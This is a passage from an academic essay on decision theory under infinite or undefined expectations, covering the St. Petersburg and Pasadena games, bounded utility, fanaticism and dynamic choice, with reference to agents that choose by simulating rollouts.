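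Stochastic dominance has a similar gap. It ranks one option above another if the first gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of utility, and a better chance of reaching some level. Altadena therefore ranks above Pasadena even when the two games use separate coins. But as *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) points out, the rule lets an agent choose either one when offered Pasadena or a sure 100.

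These games can affect ordinary choices even if nobody ever offers them. Hájek and Michael Smithson give the example of someone choosing between pizza and Chinese food. If this person assigns even a tiny probability to ending up in a Pasadena game after each dinner, neither dinner has an expected utility. The same is true of the options in a simulator that includes such a game at odds of one in a trillion, although the agent will probably never see the game in a rollout.

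### What a simulating agent would see

In 1,024 plays of St. Petersburg, about 512 will pay 2, 256 will pay 4, 128 will pay 8, and so on up to about one that pays 1,024. Each of these ten groups adds about 1 to the average, which will therefore be somewhere near 10. After a million plays there are about twenty such groups and the average is near 20. The probabilist William Feller proved that if Sₙ is the total from n plays, then

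$$\frac{S_n}{n\log_2 n} \to 1$$

in probability, meaning that for large n the ratio is very likely to be close to 1. Gut and Martin-Löf (2015), in *Generalized St. Petersburg games revisited*, extend this law to biased coins, provided that the payoffs grow just fast enough to offset the falling probabilities.

An agent choosing between this game and a guaranteed payoff of 15 will usually take the 15 after a thousand rollouts and the game after a million. The options are the same in both cases, and more rollouts would not make the average settle on a correct value.

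The agent can't predict the average precisely from the number of rollouts either. *Paul Lévy, strong approximation and the St. Petersburg paradox* (2016) describes how the gap between the average and log₂ n varies from one set of n plays to another, however large n is. In a thousand plays, the chance that at least one pays 131,072 or more is about 1.5%, and a single such payoff adds at least 131 to the average. Feller's law suggests log₂ n as a fair price per play for someone who will play n times. But *The dimension of the St. Petersburg game* (2013) notes that the law does not show whether a player who pays this price is more likely to gain or lose money. The formula also gives a price of 0 for a single play, although the game always pays at least 2.

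An agent cannot tell from rollouts alone that an expected utility does not exist. Suppose the bank cancels the game after 40 tails. The game is then worth exactly 40, but the average after a million rollouts is still about 20, and the chance that any of them would have gone beyond toss 40 is only about one in a million. The agent would need to examine the simulator to find the limit.

The average in the Pasadena game looks much more stable. After any large number of plays, it is probably close to ln 2, because large wins and losses are rare and tend to offset each other. A single payoff can shift the average of n plays by 1 or more only if its size is at least n. The chance that the first n plays include such a payoff is about 11% for a thousand plays, 6% for a million and 3% for a billion.

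These chances shrink too slowly for the average to settle. The probability that the nth play shifts the average by 1 or more is roughly 1/(n log₂ n). These probabilities sum to infinity, so such shifts keep happening forever. Sprenger and Heesen, in *The Bounded Strength of Weak Expectations*, cite Easwaran's proof that, with probability one, the average eventually takes arbitrarily high and low values.

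This makes it dangerous for an agent to decide when to stop based on the results so far. Easwaran observes that a player who can quit at any time can almost certainly secure any profit, whatever the price per play. Similarly, an agent that simulates Pasadena until its average exceeds 5 will eventually succeed, as will one that waits for an average below −5, though either may take an extremely long time. An agent has to fix the number of rollouts in advance if it wants an average near ln 2.

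Fixing the number of draws doesn't help when the payoff has a Cauchy distribution. For example, a lamp one metre from an endless straight wall points towards it at a uniformly random angle, and the payoff is the distance in metres from the point on the wall nearest the lamp to the spot of light, positive to the right and negative to the left. The payoff lies between −1 and 1 half the time, but it is more than 10 from zero about 6.3% of the time. The average of any number of independent draws has the same distribution as one draw, so the average of a million also has about a 6.3% chance of being more than 10 from zero.

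The median of a million draws from a Cauchy distribution centred on 0 will be close to 0, so an agent can locate the centre by simulation. But it can't estimate the expected utility of Cauchy payoffs, because none exists. Simple calculations can produce such payoffs. For example, the ratio of two independent, normally distributed quantities with mean zero has a Cauchy distribution, so an agent that scores options by a ratio should check how often the denominator comes close to 0.

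### Valuing a game by its weak expectation

Easwaran proposes valuing a game by the number that its average is likely to be near after many plays. A game's weak expectation is the number μ such that, for every margin δ above 0,

$$\lim_{n\to\infty} P\left(\left|\frac{S_n}{n} - \mu\right| \ge \delta\right) = 0$$

The weak expectation equals the ordinary expected utility whenever that exists. It is ln 2 for Pasadena and 1 + ln 2 for Altadena, so it correctly ranks Altadena higher even if the agent simulates the two games with separate coins. Easwaran argues that someone who pays slightly more than ln 2 per game for a large, fixed number of Pasadena games will very probably end up behind. He concludes that the weak expectation should also guide the decision whether to play once.

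St. Petersburg has no weak expectation, since its average drifts upward. Neither does philosopher Paul Bartha's Arroyo game. Its payoffs are 2, −3, 4, −5 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20 and so on. Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives the series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …, just as for Pasadena. But the chance that n plays include a gain or loss larger than n is about 63% even when n is very large, so the average never becomes steady. Two games can therefore produce the same series even though only one of them has a weak expectation.

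Easwaran argues from many plays to one, as the long-run argument for ordinary averaging does. In the ordinary case the axioms can justify that step, but Fine's result means they cannot for the Pasadena game. Alexander (2011), in *Expectations and choiceworthiness*, uses a modified Pasadena game to argue that a weak expectation can be a very poor measure of the value of a single play.

Sprenger and Heesen object even to the claim about many plays. An average that is very probably near ln 2 supports a price of ln 2 only if the agent may neglect the small probability that the average is elsewhere. They ask why the agent may not then neglect some other set of equally improbable outcomes. In the Pasadena game, for example, the losses after toss 20 have a combined probability of about one in three million. If the agent ignores them, the game's expected utility is infinite, and if it ignores the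 wins after toss 20 instead, the expected utility is minus infinity. Sprenger and Heesen apply the same reasoning to the average of n plays, whose expected utility is also undefined.

A defender of weak expectations could insist on cutting off large wins and large losses evenly. Sprenger and Heesen answer that this assumes what the defender needs to prove, but there is a stronger case for an even cut than they allow. If the agent ignores payoffs beyond some size in either direction and then raises that limit, the Pasadena game's expected utility approaches ln 2. It does so even if the limit for wins is always 1,000 times the limit for losses, because the extra wins contribute less and less as both limits rise. The agent can get a different answer only by making the cut ever more lopsided as the limits rise. Still, an agent that cares about every outcome in proportion to its utility has no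 reason to ignore any of them, so the objection succeeds against weak expectations as a general rule for such an agent.

Sprenger and Heesen think weak expectations do have a role if utility is bounded. They consider a group of agents who value money in different ways. Each agent's value function v is continuous, always rises with money and stays within fixed limits. The price that an agent would pay for the average of n plays is the sum of money worth as much to it as that gamble. Their theorem is that, for any game with weak expectation μ,

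$$v^{-1}\left(E\left[v\left(\frac{S_n}{n}\right)\right]\right) \to \mu$$

for every agent in the group. The proof uses the bound directly. Suppose values run from −1 to 1 and the average is very close to μ with probability 0.999. The other 0.001 of probability can then change the expected value by at most 0.002, however extreme the payoffs are. With enough plays, all the agents will therefore price the averaged Pasadena game at about $0.69, even if they disagree widely about a single play.

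The theorem applies to a gamble that pays the average of n games, not to one that pays their total. The value of a single play still depends on each agent's own value function. A simulating agent that will play only once therefore can't take its price from the theorem, even though the average of its rollouts is exactly what the theorem describes. Agreement may also require an enormous number of plays. The chance that one payoff shifts Pasadena's average by 1 or more stays above 0.1% until about 10^298 plays.

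### A single endless future

An infinite total can also arise without randomness. An agent that receives a reward of 1 every day forever gets an infinite total, and so does one that receives 2 every day. Discounting makes both totals finite but gives later days less weight. When discounting is inappropriate, the usual substitute is to compare the average reward per step, as *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) describes.

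Ranking futures by their average rightly puts 2 a day above 1 a day, but anything that happens only finitely often does not affect the average. A future that starts with a million days of torture and then yields 2 a day has the same average as one that yields 2 a day from the start.

Under overtaking, one future is at least as good as another if, from some step onwards, the first future's running total is never lower than the second's. *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions* (2025) calls this the catching-up criterion. The table applies it to two pairs of futures, the first from *Infinite Ethics* (Bostrom, 2011) and the second from *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems* (Jonsson, 2017).

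| Daily rewards | Total after day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Day 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, … | 3 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 13 | 15 |
| 4, 0, 4, 0, 4, 0, … | 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 12 | 12 |
| 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, … | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 1, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, … | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 7 |

In Bostrom's pair, the future that starts with 3 is ahead from day 4 onwards, so it is better. In Jonsson's pair, the lead changes every day, so overtaking ranks neither future above the other. An agent would choose the future that starts with 1 if it simulated 44 days and the one that starts with 2 if it simulated 45, and simulating more days would never settle the choice.

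Jonsson's example lets the second future's first reward be any number c. The first future is ahead by 2 − c on odd days and behind by c on even days, so the overtaking criterion ranks neither future above the other when c is between 0 and 2. One remedy is to average the lead over time. The average is 1 − c, so the first future is better if c is below 1. A discount factor very close to 1 gives almost the same answer. With a factor of 0.99, the cutoff is about 1.005.

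Another remedy is to compare the totals only at regular intervals, such as every second day. The second future would then rank higher for every c between 0 and 2. But if both futures began with the same extra day, the comparison would fall on the days when the first future is ahead, and the ranking would reverse. Jonsson rules this out by requiring that the ranking stay the same when both futures are given the same extra first reward. He also requires, among other things, that raising any day's reward count as an improvement and that swapping two days' rewards not affect the ranking.

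Suppose an agent in a world with finitely many states and actions considers only policies whose actions depend on the present state. Jonsson proves that if one of these policies is best under any ranking that meets his conditions, it is also best by the averaged lead. The averaged lead ranks every pair of futures that such policies produce, so the gaps in overtaking are not a serious obstacle for this agent.

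Outside such worlds, no explicit rule can rank every pair of futures. Jonsson cites a proof that no explicit ranking can compare every pair of endless sequences of 0s and 1s if improving any day must make a sequence better and swapping two days must make no difference. *Strict Comparisons of Infinite Utility Streams* (2025) proves that some ranking meets these conditions and strictly prefers one future in almost every pair, but a proof that such a ranking exists is little use to an agent that needs a rule it can run.

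Overtaking also depends on order, as the Pasadena game does. People, unlike days, may have no natural order. Bostrom imagines one hotel with infinitely many rooms where two in every three guests are happy, and another where only one in three is. Overtaking by room number favors the first hotel. Yet the second hotel's guests could swap rooms until its pattern matched the first's, without anyone becoming better or worse off.

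A rule that avoids this cannot rank every pair of futures. Tarsney and Wilkinson (2022), in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, discuss the principle of ranking two futures by the sum of the differences between them, provided that the sum does not depend on the order of addition. This principle ranks 0, 1, 1, 1, … above 1, 0, 0, 1, … if the two are identical from the fourth place on, because the differences are −1, 1 and 1. It cannot rank Bostrom's first pair, where the differences are −1, 2, −1, 2, repeating forever.

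When an option could lead to any of several endless futures, the agent also needs to know how much better one is than another, because, as Bostrom points out, a ranking alone cannot be combined with probabilities. Jonsson calculates the expected reward on each day and compares the resulting sequences. This is reasonable, but Tarsney and Wilkinson report that it can conflict with another attractive principle, that replacing each possible outcome with a better one is always an improvement. In infinite cases, this principle cannot hold if raising the expected value at every place is also always an improvement.

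In *Evaluating the Infinite*, Ord (2025) tries to give infinite totals definite sizes by using hyperreal numbers, which extend the ordinary numbers to include infinite ones. He represents an endless sum by the whole sequence of its running totals. A reward of 1 a day then has a total of ω, an infinite number, and a reward of 2 a day has a total of 2ω. One of Bostrom's futures has a total of about 2.5ω, and the other has a total of exactly or nearly 2ω. An agent can multiply these totals by probabilities, so a 50% chance of the better future and a 50% chance of nothing is worth about 1.25ω, which is less than the value of getting the other future for certain.

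In Jonsson's pair, however, the first future's total is higher if ω is odd and lower if ω is even. Whether ω is odd or even depends on how the hyperreals are constructed. Ord treats a comparison as true only if it holds under every construction, so he leaves this pair unranked too.

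## Whether utility may be unbounded

Games such as St. Petersburg and Pasadena are a problem only for an agent whose utility is unbounded. Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, argue that such an agent's preferences are faulty whatever rule it uses to value the games. Their example is Lin, who values every extra dollar equally at any level of wealth, and values any prospect with finitely many outcomes at its expected payoff. She also respects dominance: if one option is sure to turn out at least as well as another and may turn out better, she prefers it.

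Lin holds a ticket for a St. Petersburg game, which pays 2^n dollars if a coin first lands heads on toss n. Her ticket dominates every shortened version of the game, so it is worth more to her than any sum of money.

Someone in Long Beach offers Lin $100 and a ticket to another St. Petersburg game, played with a different coin, in exchange for her ticket. The round trip costs $50. Lin expects to end up with an equally good ticket and $50 more, so she goes. On the doorstep she reads on her phone that the other coin first landed heads on the fourth toss, which makes the other ticket worth $16. The swap would now give her $116 for a ticket she values more than any amount of money, so she refuses it and goes home with her original ticket and $50 less.

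Lin would still have gone home however much the other ticket had paid, even 2^1000 dollars, because every possible payoff is finite. She chose what she preferred at each step, but she was certain from the start to end up worse off than if she had stayed in.

Lin could avoid this trip by predicting her change of mind, but then she loses money in another case. Suppose the other ticket's owner is coming to her, and will tell her what her own ticket pays before offering to swap for a fee of $100. Whatever sum she hears, Lin will pay the fee and swap. Before the meeting, she sees this as paying $100 for an equally good ticket, so she'll pay $50 to avoid the meeting. She could have met the owner, refused the swap and kept her $50.

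### The Countable Sure Thing Principle

Russell and Isaacs trace Lin's losses to her violating what they call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. The principle applies when the ways things may turn out are divided into events, each with a positive probability. If option B is at least as good as option A given each event, then B is at least as good as A overall. If B is also strictly better given one of the events, then B is strictly better overall. For finitely many events, this is equivalent to Savage's sure-thing principle, which Russell and Isaacs extend to infinitely many.

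Call Lin's ticket A and the other ticket B. If we group the possibilities by what A pays, Lin prefers B in every group, because A is then worth a known sum. B is therefore better overall, by the principle. If we instead group them by what B pays, she prefers A in every group, so A is also better overall. This is a contradiction, because she can't strictly prefer each ticket to the other.

The same reasoning rules out any prospect X that is better than all of its own outcomes. Replacing each outcome with a fresh chance at X would improve every case, so the resulting prospect would be better than X, but it is the same prospect as X.

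Giving the ticket an infinite value doesn't solve Lin's problem either. Anything worth more than every sum of money, as true love may be, is also worth more than the ticket, which is sure to pay a finite sum. So no possible outcome is exactly as good as the ticket, and measuring utility with a new kind of number won't create one.

The principle doesn't quite require bounded utility. Someone may think a trip to the aquarium infinitely better than a trip to the park, and so prefer any chance of the aquarium to a certain trip to the park. The principle excludes only an endless sequence of prospects in which each is at least twice as good as the one before, measured from the same baseline. Russell and Isaacs show that complete, transitive preferences that obey the principle can always be represented by lists of bounded utilities. The agent compares prospects by the average of the first entry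 and uses later entries only to break ties. If every outcome trades off against every other at some finite rate, the list has only one entry, and utility is bounded.

### Which premise to give up

Lin's reliance on dominance is hard to fault, because without it she could be indifferent between a game that stops paying after ten tosses and one that keeps paying.

Goodsell (2023), in *Unbounded Utility*, derives a contradiction from the countable principle without assuming completeness, which looks like the weaker assumption because an agent may be unable to compare two games with infinitely many outcomes. The argument compares two St. Petersburg games played on the same series of coin tosses. Early starts at the first toss, and Late starts at the second. If Late pays 2^n, then Early pays 2 when the first toss is heads and 2^(n+1) when it is tails, which averages 2^n + 1. Early is therefore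 better by 1 on average whatever Late pays, so by the countable principle it is better overall, even though both games offer the same payoffs with the same probabilities.

A third game, Separate, is played with another coin. We can group the possibilities by the number of tosses in the longer of Early and Separate. If the longer game takes n tosses, both games have finitely many possible payoffs, with the same chances, so they are equally good in every group and therefore overall. By the same argument, Late and Separate are equally good. Early is then exactly as good as Late, which contradicts the result that Early is better. The only comparisons this argument assumes at the start are between prospects with finitely many outcomes.

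A shorter proof needs neither completeness nor transitivity. Let x₀ be a baseline, and suppose there are outcomes x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, each more than twice as good as the last. In terms of preference, this means that the agent prefers an even chance of x₀ or x₁ to x₀ itself, and an even chance of x₀ or the next outcome to each later one. Consider the prospect

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}x_0 + \tfrac{1}{4}x_1 + \tfrac{1}{8}x_2 + \tfrac{1}{16}x_3 + \cdots$$

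Replace every outcome in L with the even chance that the agent likes better:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}x_0+\tfrac{1}{2}x_1\right) + \tfrac{1}{4}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}x_0+\tfrac{1}{2}x_2\right) + \tfrac{1}{8}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}x_0+\tfrac{1}{2}x_3\right) + \cdots = L$$

Each replacement is an improvement, so the agent prefers L to itself. The proof assumes unbounded utility, antisymmetry (the agent never prefers both A to B and B to A), and a strong form of dominance, under which improving every part of an infinite mixture improves the whole. This last assumption is the countable principle stated for probabilities.

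If outcomes can be unboundedly bad as well as unboundedly good, even a weaker assumption fails. Suppose a game pays 1, −3, 9, −27 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. If we pair 1 with −3, they contribute 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, and each later pair also contributes a negative amount, so every part of the game is worse than nothing. But if we leave the 1 on its own and pair −3 with 9, −27 with 81 and so on, every part is better than nothing. An agent that can value this game must accept that good parts can make up a bad whole, or bad parts a good one.

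The remaining option is to reject the countable principle itself. Russell and Isaacs defend it with the argument many people use for Savage's version. In the staged form of Allais's lottery, an agent with the common preferences makes a plan and then drops it after learning something. Lin does the same, and the only difference is that her question has infinitely many possible answers. Ordinary questions do too, such as exactly what she will see when she next looks out of the window.

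Some philosophers deny that choices at different times have to cohere. On their view, Lin at home and Lin on the doorstep are like two players in a game who each choose well but do badly together. This would excuse Lin, but it would also excuse Allais's choosers, so it gives no reason to accept one principle and reject the other. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne offer a reason specific to infinity. If each of infinitely many plans is worse than some other, nobody can be blamed for choosing a plan that another one beats. But this doesn't excuse Lin, because no plan dominates staying at home.

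Lin also treats information strangely. In ideal conditions, an agent that maximises expected utility never gives anything up to avoid learning something, but Lin would rather commit herself to the swap than let the result of ticket B guide her. If a friend with the same beliefs and tastes had seen that result and could only advise her what to do, Lin would want to ignore the advice.

Goodsell accepts these consequences and gives up the countable principle. He keeps completeness, transitivity, independence and stochastic dominance, and proves that they are consistent with unbounded utility. But the proof doesn't show why Lin's loss of $50 should count as rational when a similar loss counts against Allais's choosers. Anyone who uses the staged lottery to defend independence needs to explain this difference.

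### Agents that consider every computable world

Unbounded utility is a problem for an agent like AIXI, which gives some weight to every computable hypothesis, even if nobody ever offers it such a ticket. Peter de Blanc proved in 2007 that, under some technical assumptions, if such an agent's utility is unbounded, then every policy has an undefined expected utility.

Short programs can describe enormous quantities. Suppose a program describes a world with utility 10^10, and ten more bits turn this into 10 to the power of 10^10. The extra bits divide the program's weight by 1,024, but they multiply the utility by a number with about ten billion digits. Another ten bits repeat the exponentiation and multiply the utility by a far larger factor. The products of weight and utility keep growing, so their sum can't converge.

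Ordinary evidence doesn't remove these hypotheses. A program can match everything the agent has seen so far and produce the enormous payoff tomorrow.

### Bounded utility

A limit on utility would stop Lin from losing money for nothing. Suppose she doesn't care about winnings above 2^40 dollars, roughly a trillion. Her ticket is then worth $41. The other ticket and the $100 together bring at least $102, so she swaps whatever she reads on her phone. If the limit is 2^1000 dollars, her ticket is worth $1,001, and she goes home unless the other ticket pays at least $1,024, which happens 1 time in 512. But those rare swaps are so profitable that the opportunity is worth about $990, which easily justifies the fare.

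The price is near-indifference at the top of the scale. Suppose the utility of n happy lives is

$$u(n) = 1 - 2^{-n/10^{10}}$$

so that each extra ten billion lives closes half of the remaining gap to 1. A world with 100 billion happy lives has a utility of about 0.999. Another 900 billion lives then add less than 0.001, which is what the first 14 million lives add to an empty world.

Goodsell gives a sharper version, crediting the argument to Vann McGee. Imagine two gambles on a coin toss:

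| Gamble | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Chocolate | One happy person, who gets an extra chocolate bar | 100n people are born, but 99n die painlessly as babies and n have happy lives |
| No chocolate | The same person without the bar | All 100n people have happy lives |

If the utility of happy lives is bounded, then for a large enough n, the other 99n lives add less utility than the chocolate bar, so the gamble with the chocolate bar is better. Goodsell finds this conclusion ridiculous, and it is hard to disagree.

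Russell and Isaacs distrust intuitions about very large numbers. They cite an experiment in which people would pay no more to save 20,000 birds than to save 2,000. This is a good reason to doubt the feeling that a tiny chance of a vast reward can't be worth much, but it is a poor answer to the chocolate case, because the intuition there gives the additional lives their full weight. Russell and Isaacs say that cases like this one leave them unsure what to think.

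A bounded scale also makes present choices depend on distant facts. With the function above, the value of saving one life halves for every ten billion other happy lives. An agent that learned of 100 billion happy people in another galaxy would have to value saving each life here about a thousandth as much as before, even if it could never affect that galaxy.

### Recklessness and timidity

The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show that the difficulty also arises in games with finitely many outcomes. In their example, someone about to die holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers a series of trades, each of which multiplies the number of years by ten and the probability of getting them by 0.999. Each trade looks good, but after 50,000 of them the ticket is for 10^50,000 years, and the chance of getting them is about 2 in 10^22.

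An agent that prefers each new ticket to the last, and whose preferences are transitive, must prefer the final ticket to a guaranteed year of life. Beckstead and Thomas call this reckless. An agent that refuses one of the trades is timid, because it gives up an enormous gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. An agent can avoid both only by rejecting transitivity. Averaging unbounded utilities over possible outcomes leads to recklessness, or fanaticism, in which a small enough chance of a good enough outcome outweighs any ordinary good.

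Suppose a timid agent gives n years of life a utility of n/(n + 1,000). It makes six trades and stops with a 99.4% chance of a million years. No number of years would tempt it to trade again, which makes stopping there seem less sensible. A million years already has a utility just above 0.999, and another trade would multiply the utility of a longer life, which is always below 1, by 0.999.

Recklessness can sound reasonable when the stakes are low. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne imagine a Methuselah who would give up a dollar for any chance, however small, of a long enough life. But he would also give up any finite lifespan to play a St. Petersburg game paid in years, even though the game is certain to give him a finite lifespan, and he would then face all of Lin's problems. Timidity seems to me less of a problem than recklessness for an agent that must make choices, because it leads to strange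 choices only near the top of the utility scale, and the designer can set the top very high. Raising the top moves those strange choices further up the scale, but it also makes the agent behave more like a reckless one below it.

### Ignoring small probabilities

An agent could keep unbounded utility and treat very small probabilities as zero. An agent that averages 1,000 rollouts already comes close to doing this by accident. A deliberate rule needs a threshold, and any threshold looks arbitrary.

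The result can also depend on how the agent divides up the outcomes. Suppose it ignores any outcome less likely than 1 in a million, and an option has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a disaster. If the agent distinguishes disasters by the hour of the week in which they happen, each of the 168 versions has a probability of about 1 in 17 million, so the agent ignores them all. The agent can avoid this dependence by ranking the outcomes from worst to best and ignoring a fixed amount of probability at each end.

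That repair doesn't help with repeated risks. An agent that accepts a 1 in 2 million chance of death every minute, because each chance is below the threshold, has about a 99% chance of dying within 19 years. It could apply the threshold to its whole policy instead, but then whether it should ignore one risk depends on how many others it will take.

A threshold also brings back the incoherence over time that made Lin's preferences look faulty. Suppose a gamble has a 1.5 in a million chance of yielding 10 million, and the alternative is a sure 1. The agent prefers the gamble, whose expected value is 15. Now suppose it gets this choice only if a coin lands heads. Before the toss, the gamble's chance of success is 0.75 in a million, which the agent ignores, so it plans to take the sure 1. If the coin lands heads, the chance rises to 1.5 in a million and the agent switches to the gamble.

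Martin Smith and Frank Hong use knowledge to decide which possibilities an agent can ignore. They hold that whatever an agent knows has a probability of 1, and that we know, for example, that a fair coin won't land heads 100 times in a row. Goodsell replies with the example of a dart thrown at a board. Unless the dart is certain to hit one of finitely many points, we can divide the board into infinitely many regions that each have a positive probability. A gamble that pays 1 divided by the probability of the region hit then has no finite average, because each region adds 1 to the sum. Smith and Hong would have to show that nobody could face this gamble.

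### Admitting only prospects with a finite average

If an agent faces only acts with finite expected utility, as in Wakker's version of Savage's theorem, it can average utilities as usual and never faces Lin's ticket. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave a practical reason to expect this. He argued that nobody has an unlimited bank, so anyone who offers a St. Petersburg game is lying.

Goodsell points out that the offer needn't be reliable. Suppose the chance that the bank pays a prize of 2^n is only 1/n. The average is then 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which still grows without limit. To exclude such cases, the agent must be sure that the chance of payment falls fast enough. Goodsell adds that if utility grows with the number of happy lives, Jeffrey's view requires the number of happy lives in the universe to have a finite average. It would be as odd to learn this from decision theory as to learn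 that the amount of gold in the universe has a finite average.

An agent could enforce the condition by lowering the probability of each hypothesis in proportion to the utility at stake. Its expected utilities would then exist, but its beliefs would depend on its preferences, so two agents with the same evidence would disagree about how much gold there is if only one of them cared about gold.

Limiting each decision to finitely many possible outcomes doesn't work well either. Suppose a child may one day face any of infinitely many decisions, each with finitely many outcomes. The parents' decision about how to raise the child then has infinitely many outcomes.

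### Extending expected value

The remaining approach is to accept prospects without an average and find a better way to compare them. Colyvan's method of averaging the difference between two options fails when Altadena and Pasadena use separate coins, because the differences then have no average. Meacham's *Difference Minimizing Theory* solves this by having the agent sort each option's outcomes from worst to best and compare the two options at each percentile. Altadena is then ahead by exactly 1 at every percentile.

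Matching by rank also works when the option chosen affects the probabilities. In one of Meacham's examples, a small bet wins or loses 1 on a fair coin, while a big bet wins or loses 2 on a coin that gives the bettor a two-thirds chance of winning.

| Share of probability | Big bet | Small bet | Difference × share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | −2 | −1 | −1/3 |
| Next sixth | 2 | −1 | 1/2 |
| Highest half | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |

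The total favors the big bet by 2/3, which equals the difference in expected utility. When the differences have no average, Meacham uses a technique from Easwaran, leaving out differences above some limit and then raising the limit. The Pasadena game then comes out better than receiving nothing by ln 2.

Meacham's theory has a strange consequence when someone offers double or nothing on a St. Petersburg game. The resulting game pays 0 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on. These are the chances in the original game, except that 0 has replaced 2. The new game is therefore worse by 1, so under Meacham's theory an agent must refuse a bet at fair odds. An even stranger result follows if one ticket doubles the original payoff on heads and pays nothing on tails, while another does the reverse. The average of their payoffs always equals the original payoff,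 yet the original game is better than either ticket. Meacham accepts this and concludes that double or nothing is fair only in finite cases. Rejecting the result would mean rejecting stochastic dominance, so accepting it seems right for anyone who keeps unbounded utility.

In *Symmetries of Value*, Goodsell (2025) starts from general principles instead of a method of addition. Adding the same amount to every payoff of two prospects, or multiplying all their payoffs by the same positive number, shouldn't change which is better. Reversing the sign of every payoff should reverse the ranking. These principles are consistent with the axioms Goodsell kept when he gave up the countable principle, and they settle some hard cases.

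Consider a game P that pays −2, 4, −8, 16 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. Its running total alternates between −1 and 0. But P is also an even chance of −2 or of a fresh copy of P with every payoff multiplied by −2:

$$P = \tfrac{1}{2}(-2) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-2P)$$

Suppose P is better than a sure −1/2. Then −2P is worse than a sure 1, because multiplying by −2 reverses the order. So P is worse than an even chance of −2 or 1, which is worth −1/2, and this contradicts the supposition. A similar contradiction follows if P is worse than −1/2, so P is exactly as good as −1/2. The same reasoning gives the game that pays 1, −3, 9, −27 and so on a value of 1/5, even though we can divide it into parts that are all worse than nothing.

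With a further assumption about continuity, Goodsell derives a value of ln 2 for the Pasadena game, and also for the Arroyo game, which has no weak expectation. This derivation supports those values better than the order of the terms in a series does. But the argument for P works only if the agent can compare P with −1/2. Goodsell's earlier proof that a complete ranking is consistent relies on a mathematical object that nobody can construct explicitly, so it doesn't give an agent a program for making every comparison.

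### The value of the future

These games would matter much more if every real option resembled them. Wilkinson (2026) argues in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* that every real option may resemble them, at least for an agent that adds up the value of all lives, whenever they occur. He models the distant future as clusters of civilisation that drift too far apart to affect one another. Each cluster may die out or found new ones, and the more clusters there are, the less likely it is that all of them will die out. The average life may turn out good or bad. Very large totals, positive or negative, are then too probable for the expected value to exist.

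The model is speculative, and endless growth may be physically impossible. Wilkinson replies that the problem arises if the agent gives the model any positive probability, because mixing it with models that have a defined expected value still leaves the overall expected value undefined. The agent then could not use expected value to compare any two options, even two breakfast cereals that lead to identical prospects for the future.

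Wilkinson shows that a utility function that flattens out quickly enough at extreme totals would restore the comparisons. He also looks for a solution that doesn't flatten value. Weak expectations don't exist for these prospects. With outcomes matched by rank, Colyvan's method can be used to show that saving a life now is an improvement, but it still can't compare options that differ in the probability of human extinction.

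Wilkinson proposes removing an equal slice of probability from the top and bottom of the distribution, averaging what is left, and letting the slices shrink towards zero. If the average approaches a limit, that limit is the prospect's value. A prospect symmetric around 0 has value 0. For harder cases, the agent matches two options by rank and applies the same procedure to their differences. This method ranks all of Wilkinson's test cases, including those involving extinction.

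The method violates independence, so mixing two options with the same third option can change which is better. It also leads to an extreme form of fanaticism. In Wilkinson's model, if the future is more likely to be good than bad, even the slightest increase in humanity's chance of surviving to reach it outweighs any finite benefit to people alive now. Meacham's theory has the same implication, and Wilkinson suspects that every faithful extension of expected value does. A simulating agent would find such a rule very hard to follow, because its choices would depend on probability differences far smaller than the sampling error in its rollouts.

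## Predicting one's own choices

Every plan of several steps includes a forecast of what the agent will do later. An agent that simulates agreeing to a job has to predict what it will do when the work is due. Sparse sampling assumes it will take the best action available at that point. This is a good forecast if the agent will still want the same things and act on them, but many agents won't.

### Three ways to treat a later choice

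In *Sophisticated present bias*, Collins offers an agent a choice between $100 next week and $110 in two weeks. The agent multiplies the value of a payment by 0.95 for each week of delay, and by another 0.95 if it has to wait at all. Today it values the $100 at 0.95 × 0.95 × 100 ≈ 90.3 and the $110 at 0.95 × 0.95² × 110 ≈ 94.3, so it wants to wait for the $110. Next week it will value the $100 at the full 100 and the $110 at only 0.95 × 0.95 × 110 ≈ 99.3, so it will want to take the $100.

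An ordinary discount factor of 0.95, without the extra penalty, causes no such reversal. The $110 is worth more both today (99.3 to 95) and next week (104.5 to 100). But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) cites experiments suggesting that people and other animals often discount in a way that does cause reversals. Its example is someone who always plans to save for retirement but, whenever the time comes, prefers one more small indulgence first.

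Suppose the agent can also commit today to waiting, which reduces the later payment by $3. A guaranteed $107 in two weeks is worth 91.7 to it now. Whether it commits depends on how it treats next week's choice.

| Agent | Forecast for next week | Choice today | What it receives | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | It will wait | Stays free | $100 next week | 90.3 |
| Sophisticated | It will take the $100 | Binds itself | $107 in two weeks | 91.7 |
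| Resolute | It will wait | Stays free | $110 in two weeks | 94.3 |

A naive agent assumes that it can follow any path through the tree of choices, and starts on the one it currently prefers. Lin was naive when she paid to travel to a ticket swap that she would refuse on arrival. A sophisticated agent starts from the last choice, works out what it will prefer then, and plans backwards from that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives the example of Ulysses, who has his crew tie him to the mast because he predicts that the sirens' song will make him want to stay on their island. A resolute agent makes the plan that looks best at the start and carries it out, whatever it prefers later.

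The sophisticated agent can be uncertain about its later choice. If it thinks it will wait with probability p, staying free is worth 94.3p + 90.3(1 − p), which is more than 91.7 only if p is above about 0.37.

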